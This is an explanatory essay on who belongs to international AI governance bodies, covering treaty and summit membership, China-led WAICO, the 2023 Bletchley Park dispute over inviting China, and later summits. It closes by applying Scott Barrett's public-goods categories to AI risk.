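# Who should belong to an international AI body: China, rival powers and the terms of membership

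## What it means to belong to an international AI body

An international AI body is any standing organisation, treaty, network or summit series through which states deal jointly with artificial intelligence (AI). Some are older institutions that added AI to their existing work, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies. Others deal only with AI, and nearly all of them were set up in 2020 or later.

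*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual case for such bodies. People can use an AI system from across a border, and an accident or misuse in one country can do harm in another, so national regulation may not protect even the country that adopts it. A lead in AI also brings geopolitical advantage, which makes governments reluctant to restrain their own developers. The worry is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

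An international body can be universal, meaning that any recognised state may join, or a club, whose existing members choose who may join. Membership is an awkward question for an AI body because most of the companies that build frontier AI are American or Chinese, and the two governments are rivals. The question became a public quarrel in 2023, when Britain invited China to an AI summit at Bletchley Park. There are several Western-led clubs, and since July 2026 there has also been a China-led organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Beijing presents as open to every state.

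### Kinds of body

A summit series is the loosest kind of international body. One government hosts and chooses the guests, and the delegations usually issue a joint declaration without legal force. The AI summits work this way. Nobody is a member between meetings, and the next host may invite different guests.

A network of agencies links technical offices rather than foreign ministries. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, government institutes that test advanced models compare their methods. Each institute acts under its own national law, and the network has no power to compel them.

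A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. The example in AI is the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union (EU). The convention's reach is wider than Europe, and its preamble refers to extending co-operation to other states (Council of Europe, 2024).

A standing organisation, such as the OECD, has staff, a budget and rules for taking decisions. A treaty usually creates the organisation, so the two kinds overlap. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), WAICO is established as an independent intergovernmental organisation by an agreement that states sign and then ratify.

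The newest United Nations bodies don't fit any of these descriptions well. *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Russian text of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, set the terms for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel consists of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity, so no state is a member. The dialogue is a recurring meeting open to all UN member states.

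Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, roughly measured these differences by giving fifteen AI governance arrangements a point for each of five features: a published charter, a budget, a secretariat, voting rules and a clear definition of who belongs. The Bletchley and Seoul summits each scored 2 out of 5. The network of safety institutes scored 3, as did the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a code for advanced AI. The OECD's AI principles and the Council of Europe convention each scored 4. WAICO scored 1, but it was assessed in June 2026, a month before any state had signed its founding agreement. The convention's 4 seems generous, because the treaty was not yet in force, while the OECD principles, with the same score, are the work of a functioning organisation.

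### Grades of belonging

A guest attends once, at the host's discretion, and gains no rights by attending. When 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and representatives of countries that did not sign also attended.

An observer may attend meetings regularly and usually speak, but cannot vote. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See are observers at the Council of Europe, and this status can be valuable. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, lists all five among the participants in drafting the Council's AI convention, along with six other non-member states, including Australia and Israel.

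A government can be called a "signatory" to either a summit declaration or a treaty. Signing a declaration states a political position and creates no legal duty, whereas signing a treaty is a step towards a legal obligation and already has some legal effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of the convention, explains that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

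A party is a state that has ratified, accepted or acceded to the treaty, and it is bound in full by the treaty's terms once the treaty is in force. States can wait a long time between signing and ratifying. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Andorra, Georgia and Iceland as signatories from 5 September 2024, Canada and Japan from February 2025, and Albania from June 2026, all without a ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in September it was still the only signatory to have done so. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

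Portfolio offers a procedural reason for the delay and a political one. Ratification may require parliamentary votes, legal review and new domestic rules. The political reason is that entry into force would start the work of a Conference of the Parties, which could not punish governments but would interpret the convention and watch how they apply it. Governments can therefore get credit for signing early and postpone this scrutiny by ratifying late.

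A member has full rights in a body, normally including a vote. Where a treaty creates an organisation, a state usually becomes a member by becoming a party to the treaty. The founding agreement of the Global Green Growth Institute, which advises on green development, follows this rule but includes a grace period. States that had signed but not ratified the agreement when it entered into force could vote and sit on the council only at the first session of the assembly.

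Official statements about WAICO use these words more loosely. The Chinese ministry described the 29 states that signed in July as founding members from that day. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By 9 November the ministry's spokesman was counting 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Yet at the same briefing he presented China's ratification, which its legislature had just approved, as the first.

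Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China is the depositary, the government that receives such notices. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree, though the date probably applies only to the decree. For now, it is safer to read the figure of 38 as the number of signatories than as the number of parties.

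### Invitation, obligation and decision

Those whom the organisers invite, those whom the rules bind and those who make the decisions are frequently different, but arguments about membership often confuse them. The United States, for example, helped to draft the Council of Europe convention and signed it, but has not ratified it, so the convention does not bind it.

Countries can also be bound by a treaty without having a vote in its assembly. KEI, a non-governmental group that works on intellectual property, gives the example of the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to copy books for blind readers. No EU country has ratified the treaty in its own name, because the EU joined on behalf of them all. EU law obliges the member countries to apply it, but they attend the assembly as observers while the EU casts a single vote. The Green Growth rule did the opposite by letting states vote for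 one session under an agreement they had not ratified.

Voting is also only part of how an international body makes decisions. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) considers several ways governments might build AI institutions, including a body that only coordinates its members' efforts. She argues that even in this body, agreeing on a common approach would exclude others, participants with more resources would be more likely to dominate, and the results might harm countries that never had a seat. A well-resourced observer could have more influence over a text than a small state with a vote. Stix also recommends that the founders settle the procedure for admitting members at the outset. That seems wise, since new institutions are hard to change and the power to approve applicants is a large part of the power to make decisions.

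### The main bodies in late 2026

A group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 around human rights and shared democratic values. The partnership has operated within the OECD since 2024.

| Body | Type | Number of members | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Summit series | None fixed; each host invites | Attends by invitation | Attends by invitation |
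| OECD | Standing organisation | 38 (end of 2025) | Yes | No |
| Global Partnership on AI | Partnership within the OECD | 44 (2024) | Yes | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Informal group of governments | 7 states and the EU | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force | 1 party, the EU (September 2026) | Signatory, not a party | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Network of agencies | 10, including the EU (at launch, 2024) | Yes | No |
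| UN scientific panel | Panel of experts | 40 individuals | No state is a member | No state is a member |
| UN global dialogue | Recurring UN meeting | Open to all 193 UN members | Entitled to attend | Entitled to attend |
| WAICO | Standing organisation, being set up | 38 signatories (November 2026) | No | Yes, as host |

The summits and the UN are the only international AI forums that include both the United States and China, and neither produces binding rules on AI. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that China's ambassador to Washington publicly invited the United States to join WAICO in November 2026. Smaller states have more freedom to sign agreements on both sides. Georgia, for example, signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

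### Tasks and the members they need

The purpose of an international AI body determines which states it needs as members. Ho and colleagues list eight functions that such bodies might perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as computing power. Four of these affect membership most directly: assessing the science, setting standards, checking compliance and sharing benefits.

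Assessing the science means establishing what experts agree on about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ho and colleagues warn that an AI counterpart would have little research on advanced AI to draw on, and that its work may become politicised. Such a body most needs competent people whose findings rival governments will accept, which argues for appointing scientists rather than diplomats, and from a wide range of countries. If a state stays away, the damage is limited, because its researchers can still contribute and others can read what they publish. The damage would be greater if the state's companies held evidence about frontier models that outsiders could not see.

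Setting standards means writing down how developers should build, test and release AI systems. A small group can do this if others later adopt the result. Ho and colleagues cite the precedent of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It has about forty members, but some two hundred jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Starting small may also help a body act sooner, since Stix notes that a coordinating body with more members may spend more of its time on mutual understanding first. The drawback comes when the drafters need outsiders to sign up, because a state with a large AI industry can use its exclusion from the drafting as an excuse to ignore the text.

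A body that checks compliance needs as members the states where the activity takes place. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI inspectorate with a hundred members but without the United States and China would have very little frontier AI to inspect. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, but they do not rule it out, since the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. In 2023 they found little international oversight or certification of AI. The Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties, which would at least follow how governments apply the AI convention, still cannot begin its work.

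Sharing benefits means giving countries access to AI systems, and to the training and infrastructure they need to use them. This requires members that can provide these things as well as members that lack them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives, and the early signatories suit that purpose. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the first 29. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegation used the organisation's first meeting, in Beijing, to call for fair and affordable access to models, infrastructure and computing power for all countries.

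A body that distributes access to AI mostly benefits from having many members, but there are limits to what its better-equipped members can share. A general-purpose model that helps a hospital may also help a weapons programme, and Ho and colleagues think this could hamper wide distribution. They also suggest, more speculatively, that access to frontier AI could persuade states to join a regime with rules. A body built on that bargain would need the states that build frontier AI both to supply the benefits and to submit to the checks.

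## The dispute over inviting China to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park

As host of the 2023 summit on frontier AI, Britain had to decide whether to invite only allies or to include China, the main rival to the American developers. It invited China but held part of the meeting without it.

### The invitation and its critics

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, first set out plans for a summit, according to Global Government Forum's *UK to host global AI safety summit* (2023). On 24 August his government announced that it would take place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. In the government's press release, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that no country could solve the challenges of AI alone, and the government promised to rally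 "leading AI nations" but named no guests.

Sunak had also said that the summit would be open to "like-minded" countries. This conflicted with describing it as a meeting of leading AI nations, because China was one of them and few people in British politics considered it like-minded.

Cleverly confirmed on 19 September that China had been invited. Hughes (2023), in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, reported that the news came shortly after public confirmation that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. According to HuffPost UK, the researcher was suspected of spying for Beijing and insisted that he was innocent. Cleverly had just become the first foreign secretary to visit China in five years. He defended the invitation on safety grounds, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded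 one of the leading nations in the technology.

Reporters then asked Sunak's spokesman whether China counted as like-minded. Without using the word, he replied that China was an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and that Britain would engage with it only where that served the British public. He in effect dropped like-mindedness as the condition for an invitation, though that condition later returned for one session. According to Hughes, Sunak's representatives were still discussing with China and other countries exactly how each would take part.

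Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had objected before Cleverly's announcement. He told the Daily Mail, in remarks that HuffPost UK repeated, that China should stay out because it was not part of the "free world", and that engaging with a threat "only makes us look weak". Some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to classify China formally as a threat, but Sunak had only called it an "epoch-defining challenge".

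Relations between Washington and Beijing worsened in October. The United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a day later President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed barriers and unilateral coercive measures. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, judged in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) that China, which had accepted the invitation, was keeping open the option of withdrawing late.

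On the morning of 26 October, a week before the summit, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told the BBC that China had accepted its invitation (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). Sunak then acknowledged in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that some people wanted China excluded, but said that a serious AI strategy had to involve "at least trying to engage" every leading AI power.

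Former prime minister Liz Truss published a letter the same day asking Sunak to withdraw the invitation. In the letter, quoted in City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people, that it saw AI as a means of control, and that no reasonable person expected it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. She also pointed out that Dowden, as digital secretary in 2020, had ordered the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. Downing Street answered that its position had not changed. Sunak told reporters that he couldn't say with "100% certainty" that China would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

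### Who attended which session

China did attend the summit, represented by Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Alibaba and Tencent.

All delegations took part in the same programme on the first day. Wu spoke at the opening plenary, and the delegates then divided among eight roundtables. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about these risks.

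The organisers planned two simultaneous meetings for the second day. Sunak would host a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan reconvened her international counterparts. Britain published this plan on 16 October, before Truss wrote her letter, in a programme also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

Press accounts of China's part in the second day conflicted. *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit*, an AFP report published by eNCA, reported that China was not invited to that day's more sensitive discussions. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) then carried a statement from Wu's ministry that he had attended on the Thursday, although he had not appeared in the handshakes or the group photograph. The British government declined to comment on individual countries.

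Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave the clearest account in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said that ministers from all 28 countries were invited to Donelan's meeting on the second day, and that China took part in it fully. Only Sunak's meeting that day was limited to like-minded countries, so Chinese officials were excluded from that meeting but not from the whole day.

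The governments at that meeting were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, together with the European Union. They and the leading Western AI companies agreed to work together to test new models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the agreement.

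Reuters reported that China had not backed the testing plan and that its ministry would not say why. Clifford denied any disagreement, saying the organisers had never intended to discuss testing with China. His version fits the published programme, though he had an interest in making the event seem to have gone smoothly.

He gave a legal and a political reason for the separate meeting. The legal reason was that Western AI companies did not serve customers in China and Chinese companies served none outside it, so the two groups of governments had different companies to deal with. The political reason was that the governments in Sunak's meeting had "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation". The legal reason alone can't explain the guest list, because American chatbots had many users in India and Brazil, yet both countries were only in Donelan's meeting. The choice of governments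 seems to have depended mostly on trust between security partners.

### The Bletchley Declaration

China did sign the text released on the first day, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the participants affirmed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, and meet again in 2024.

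The declaration ends with a list of the countries represented. It contains the European Union and 28 states, including China, the United States and Britain. New Zealand was on the list of confirmed attendees but not in the declaration, which it joined in October 2024. The declaration does include Chile, which was missing from the attendee list. The published text shows no signatures, but British ministers and Clifford all described the 28 governments as having signed.

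At Donelan's meeting, the same countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each government would nominate an expert to an advisory panel. Clifford told the MPs that he expected most of the nominees to be academics from outside government, and that this would let all 28 countries take part on equal terms.

### The case for inviting China

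Sunak and Cleverly never fully laid out their argument for inviting China, but it has four premises: AI risks cross borders, China is a leading AI developer, rules made without China would leave the risks from Chinese AI in place, and China is more likely to cooperate if others invite it than if they exclude it.

Hardly anyone disputed that the risks cross borders, and the 28 governments affirmed it in the declaration. A Chinese model could threaten Britain even if Chinese and Western companies were in "two separate universes", as Clifford put it in his evidence. That separation might make an unsafe Chinese chatbot mostly China's problem, but Clifford said the planned security tests would focus on large cyber-attacks and on help with biological attacks, and someone could use a Chinese model to plan either of these against Britain. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the committee, remarked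 that the commercial separation could change, and it has, as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have since released models that people anywhere can download. The premise that the risks cross borders is therefore stronger today than when Sunak relied on it.

Neither side disputed China's importance as an AI developer. Clifford called it the second-biggest AI power by most measures, and said that the companies able to train the largest models were all in the United States, London or China. A commentator in the South China Morning Post likewise ranked China second to the United States in AI investment and development. Truss objected to how China used its strength.

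Cleverly's point about excluding a leading nation concerned rules, but the summit made none, so this argument for inviting China was weaker than it sounded. The summit's one practical arrangement, on testing, did not cover Chinese models, so China's attendance left its share of the risk unchanged. Clifford thought Chinese models were unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as Western ones, although he hoped the standards of separate regimes might converge.

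China was already regulating its AI models. Clifford, who stressed that he was no expert, described its rules as much more stringent than anything in the West, and Chatham House counted China's detailed regulation as a reason for talking to the country. But the rules are stringent partly because they censor, and a rule that stops a chatbot from criticising the government will not necessarily stop it from helping to make a pathogen. China's regulation seems a good reason to include it in a body that would compare safety rules, but a much weaker reason to think that its presence at a two-day meeting made anyone safer.

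The claim that an invitation makes cooperation more likely is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what China would have done without one. Some evidence supports it. China sent a vice-minister even though new American chip controls two weeks earlier had given it an easy excuse to stay away. It also supported the scientific report and accepted a text that discussed catastrophic risk. In May 2025 British and Chinese officials held talks on AI and, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, agreed to keep communicating about its global governance.

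Other causes could explain much of this. Xi had launched his own initiative before the summit opened, so Beijing already wanted a part in AI governance. The talks on AI that the American and Chinese governments held in Geneva in May 2024 followed from a meeting between Xi and President Biden rather than from Bletchley. Being invited to the summits also didn't persuade China to rely on them, and it went on to found WAICO. The weaker claim, that refusing to invite China would have made cooperation harder, is plausible, and Sunak claimed little more than that when he spoke of "at least trying to engage".

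### The case against

Truss mainly objected that Beijing had "a fundamentally different attitude to the West about AI" and valued the technology for state control and national security. The government hardly disputed this, since Sunak's spokesman had called China authoritarian. But valuing AI for national security doesn't set China apart. Britain and its allies were meeting on the second day because they thought AI mattered to their own security.

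State control is a real difference, and it matters most for agreements about surveillance, privacy and free expression, where the Chinese government's own practices are among the harms that others want to prevent. Negotiators dealt with this in the declaration by using terms that a government could accept without changing how it treats its citizens. The text, which China agreed to, mentions human rights, privacy and fairness, but it lets each country classify risks according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

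The charge has less force on other risks. An authoritarian government has its own reasons to fear a terrorist with a biological weapon, or an AI system that its developers can't control. Truss would need to show that China's attitude to AI leaves no useful common interest, and she doesn't try to do so in her letter.

Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word is a stronger objection in general, but it applies poorly to this summit. It would have been serious if Britain had been giving something up in return for a Chinese promise, as states do in an arms-control treaty. China made few commitments at Bletchley that it could break, since the declaration, as Clifford told the committee, was a communiqué, "the sense of the countries", and created no formal obligations. The commentator in the South China Morning Post accepted that Truss might well be right about China's reliability but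 still supported the invitation as an attempt to build consensus on the risks.

If the text required so little of China, however, getting China to sign it was a smaller achievement than Sunak made it sound. The companies in the allied session were not bound either. Clifford admitted that in theory they could walk away from the testing agreement "tomorrow".

The third complaint was about what China would gain by attending. Some of it concerned standing, and Duncan Smith said that engagement made Britain look weak. China did use the summit to promote its views. Wu presented Xi's governance initiative to the plenary, as China Daily reported, and his delegation called for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley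 Park* (2023) then listed the initiative among several that participants had mentioned, alongside proposals from South Korea and the African Union. The hosts therefore gave China some publicity, though it had already launched the initiative on its own two weeks earlier.

Britain tried to limit the effect by keeping Wu out of the public part of the second day. Dowden had already told Bloomberg TV that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Reuters offered a more ordinary explanation, that Wu was junior to the other participants. The official silence made matters worse. A journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, although China's vice-minister had in fact been at a meeting on the same site. Sunak did not answer directly.

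China could also have gained information by attending. According to Reuters, some British lawmakers questioned whether a technological rival and military threat should attend meetings about sensitive technology. The two-day format mostly addressed this worry by keeping China out of the discussion of government access to models. But the first day also included some technical information. Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the committee that each roundtable had opened with a presentation of the government's early, partly unreviewed research on the risks. When a member asked whether the committee could have those presentations, Mian said he would have to come back with an answer, though any Chinese delegates at the roundtables had presumably seen them already. The presentations probably gave away little, since their audience included ministers, companies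 and campaigners.

In her letter, quoted by Chatham House, Truss also called for Britain to work with its allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". The best argument for this view is that friendly governments can agree on something specific and then present it to others, whereas a wide meeting tends to produce a vague text. Clifford conceded that the negotiators had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level".

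But the allies did not need to exclude China to agree among themselves. The G7 published its Hiroshima principles and code of conduct for AI developers just before the summit, and Sunak's smaller session reached its testing agreement while Chinese officials were elsewhere on the site. This objection holds only if China's presence weakened what the allies agreed, and there is no sign that it did. Britain got most of what the allies-first camp wanted, but it could not offer them a refusal to deal with Beijing, which was the main point for Duncan Smith and probably for Truss.

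### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

On the last afternoon of the summit, Sunak recalled that some people had told him not to invite China and others had said he could never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). China's signature did refute those who had thought agreement impossible, but it could not refute Truss, who had predicted that the signature would be worthless.

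The later summits provide a somewhat better test. The table gives the text that each host offered to the full range of participating states.

| Summit | Text | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Attended and signed | Attended and signed | Hosted and signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended the ministers' session, did not sign | Attended and signed | Co-hosted and signed |
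| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Attended and signed | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Attended and signed | Attended and signed | Attended and signed |

South Korea and Britain modeled the Seoul summit on Bletchley. On the first day, the same ten countries and the European Union that had met in Sunak's session held a leaders' session by video and issued their own Seoul Declaration. China joined the wider meeting of ministers the next day, as Clifford had expected, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the European Union signed.

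The critics' best evidence was that China signed the general Bletchley text but stayed out of the Seoul statement. The Seoul statement was more specific, and in it ministers undertook to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China's reasons for staying out are unclear, and at least one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, joined the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit.

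Even so, China's refusal to sign in Seoul does not fit well with Truss's view, because a government that meant to ignore whatever it agreed would have had little reason not to sign there as well. The refusal suggests that Chinese officials saw some disadvantage in signing, or at least that they read the text before deciding. It supports a different criticism of the invitation, that China would attend the meetings but avoid the commitments that mattered.

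The positions were reversed at the Paris summit, where China and about sixty other participants signed a broad statement about making AI inclusive, open and sustainable, but the United States and Britain did not. In his speech, Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The British government, by then under Labour, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

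Nobody in the 2023 dispute had predicted the outcome in Paris. France, Germany, Japan and Canada all signed the text that Britain rejected, so the split was among the allies who were supposed to agree first. This weakens the allies-first argument by showing that friendly governments can disagree about AI as much as rivals do, even over a text with no legal force. It gives little support to Sunak's case either. He had wanted China to join a common effort on safety, but fifteen months later China signed a text that his own country rejected and that was no longer mainly about safety.

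All three governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with more than eighty others. It dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI, and everything in it was voluntary. The head of the American delegation told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Evidently the American government saw no conflict between that position and endorsing the declaration.

China came to all four summits and signed at three of them. The people who invited it were right about attendance. The record gives much less support to their larger hope that engagement would lead to common work on the dangers of frontier AI. Since the Paris summit, that hope has depended on the United States and Britain as well as on China.

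### What a signature can show

A government that signs one of these texts shows that it is willing to be publicly associated with the wording. That has some value, because other governments can quote the words back to it and its own officials can cite them when they ask for money or staff. The signatures at Bletchley also showed that American and Chinese negotiators could find language on catastrophic risk that both sides could accept. Matt Warman, a former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that it was an achievement merely to have Chinese, American and EU delegates "in the same room, talking the same language".

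The Bletchley Declaration cannot show whether a government keeps its promises, because the text contains almost none. Most of its undertakings come with a phrase such as "as appropriate", and no one is responsible for checking them. China could hardly have violated the declaration, so Truss's prediction that it would not abide by what was agreed was nearly impossible to confirm or refute.

Comparing signatures across summits is also risky, because the texts differ. A government may withhold its signature because it opposes cooperation, wants a more demanding text, or dislikes one paragraph. China signed the Paris statement and Britain refused, but that does not show that China is the more reliable partner. Britain said it refused partly because the text was too weak on security, and at the time it ran the largest government institute for testing AI models.

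The most solid cooperation with China to come out of the Bletchley summit was probably the State of the Science report, which grew into the International AI Safety Report. It took more than a year of work and appeared in full in January 2025, with an advisory panel of experts nominated by thirty countries, including China and the United States. The report placed no controls on any developer. Testing whether China keeps its word on AI safety would require China to accept a definite limit that outsiders could check. The summits came closest to such a limit with the plan for risk thresholds in Seoul, which China didn't sign.

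## How membership affects what a body can achieve

China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement did the signatories little harm, because the statement was not binding. Its absence from an agreement with enforceable limits might harm them a great deal, depending on what the agreement is for. A state is a necessary member for a given task if the body cannot carry out that task without it.

Whether a country's membership is necessary also depends on how much the members want to achieve. A body that removes half of a danger has done something useful, and it has failed only if its members set out to remove more.

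### Total effort, weakest participant and best effort

The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by how different states' efforts combine to provide them, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). These goods benefit every state, whether or not it helped to pay for them.

Some of these goods depend on the total effort of all countries, and Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, calls them aggregate efforts. Cutting greenhouse gases is one example, because a ton does the same harm wherever it comes from. Other goods, which he calls weakest links, depend on the weakest participant. His clearest example is eradicating a disease, which fails if a single country lets the disease survive. A third group depends on the best effort by any one participant, and he calls these single best efforts. American researchers developed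 the polio vaccines for American use, with money from a private American foundation, and doctors now use them around the world.

Lowering the risk of AI accidents is mostly a matter of total effort, as an invented example can show. Suppose that three states host all the frontier developers. Each has a 2% chance per year of a serious accident if nobody regulates its developers, and a 0.5% chance if they follow an international body's rules. Suppose also that an accident in one state makes an accident in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one accident somewhere is then one minus the chance that all three states avoid one:

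- with no state in the body, 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%
- with two states in the body, 1 − 0.98 × 0.995², or about 3.0%
- with all three in the body, 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%

Two members can therefore achieve about two thirds of the possible reduction without the third state. Any two of the three states can roughly halve the risk, so no particular state is necessary for that goal. Getting below 2% requires all three, because the third state would keep the joint risk at 2% even if the two members made their own developers perfectly safe.

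The example assumes that the outsider carries on as before, which may overstate what a body with gaps in its membership can achieve. Barrett points out that when countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise and production can move to countries that do not. Similarly, strict AI rules could slow the members' developers and send business to the outsider. If this raised the outsider's yearly risk from 2% to 3%, the joint risk with two members would be 4.0% instead of 3.0%. If the outsider's risk rose to 5%, the body would not have reduced the joint risk at all. But the outsider might also copy the members' rules, which would give the members some of the benefit of its membership without it joining.

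Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals depends much more on the weakest participant. If a developer anywhere publishes such a model's weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run it), people can copy them and no government can recall the copies. When three companies hold equally dangerous models, thieves will target the least secure one, so good security at the other two does little to prevent theft. A body with this task needs to include every state whose developers can build the model.

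Smallpox gives some reason for hope about tasks of this kind. The last country with the disease had a strong incentive to eliminate it, because success would end the need to vaccinate. Barrett adds that some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate it, which is a different problem from unwillingness. But no country gained from being the last with smallpox, whereas the last state to allow dangerous open models might gain customers.

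Safety research is closer to the polio vaccine. If one laboratory found a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model and published it, every developer could use the method. According to Barrett, one country will probably provide such a good if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If no country benefits that much, several can share the cost, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN. A research body can get money and talent from many places, but it also needs frontier models to study, and Ho and colleagues warn that an international safety project might struggle to get access to them. The body may therefore need a member state that hosts companies with those models, but one such state is enough, so China would be a useful member rather than a necessary one. The method would still do little good in countries where developers ignored it, so its spread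 depends on total effort even if its invention does not.

Barrett treats common technical standards as another kind of problem, one of coordination. A pilot on an international flight wants to speak a language that the control tower understands, so a rule about languages needs little enforcement. A shared format for reporting AI accidents might work the same way. China's absence would be inconvenient, but it would not tempt the members to cheat. The risk is that two standards would develop, as happened with television in Europe and North America, because a state with a big enough market can do well with its own standard.

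### How near China is to the frontier

The three states in the invented example were equals, but how much China matters to a real agreement depends on how far its developers trail American ones.

A common measure of the gap is how many months a rival takes to match the performance a leading model has reached. For China, analysts often compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with the closed models that American companies keep on their own servers. Chinese developers have released many open-weight models, which outsiders can test thoroughly. But some open-weight models are American, and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed, in which case the lag of open-weight models overstates China's distance from the frontier.

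The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. An index built from public benchmarks covers many skills and lets analysts follow the gap for years, but developers can tune their models to well-known questions, which makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is. A government institute can write its own tests of hacking or of help with biological weapons. These are harder for developers to prepare for, and the results bear more directly on the danger. But such tests cover fewer skills, and a lag in hacking may differ from a lag in biology. Neither approach covers models that companies have built but not released.

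China's lag behind the United States in AI limits how long a treaty could work without China. Suppose a treaty restricts models above some dangerous level, and Chinese developers reach each level six months after the Americans. The treaty could then work without China for only six months after the first American model crossed the line. A longer lag would give an agreement among allies more time, but if the lag is short, China has to be a member almost from the start. Since negotiations take years, a lag of months leaves the allies very little time to spare.

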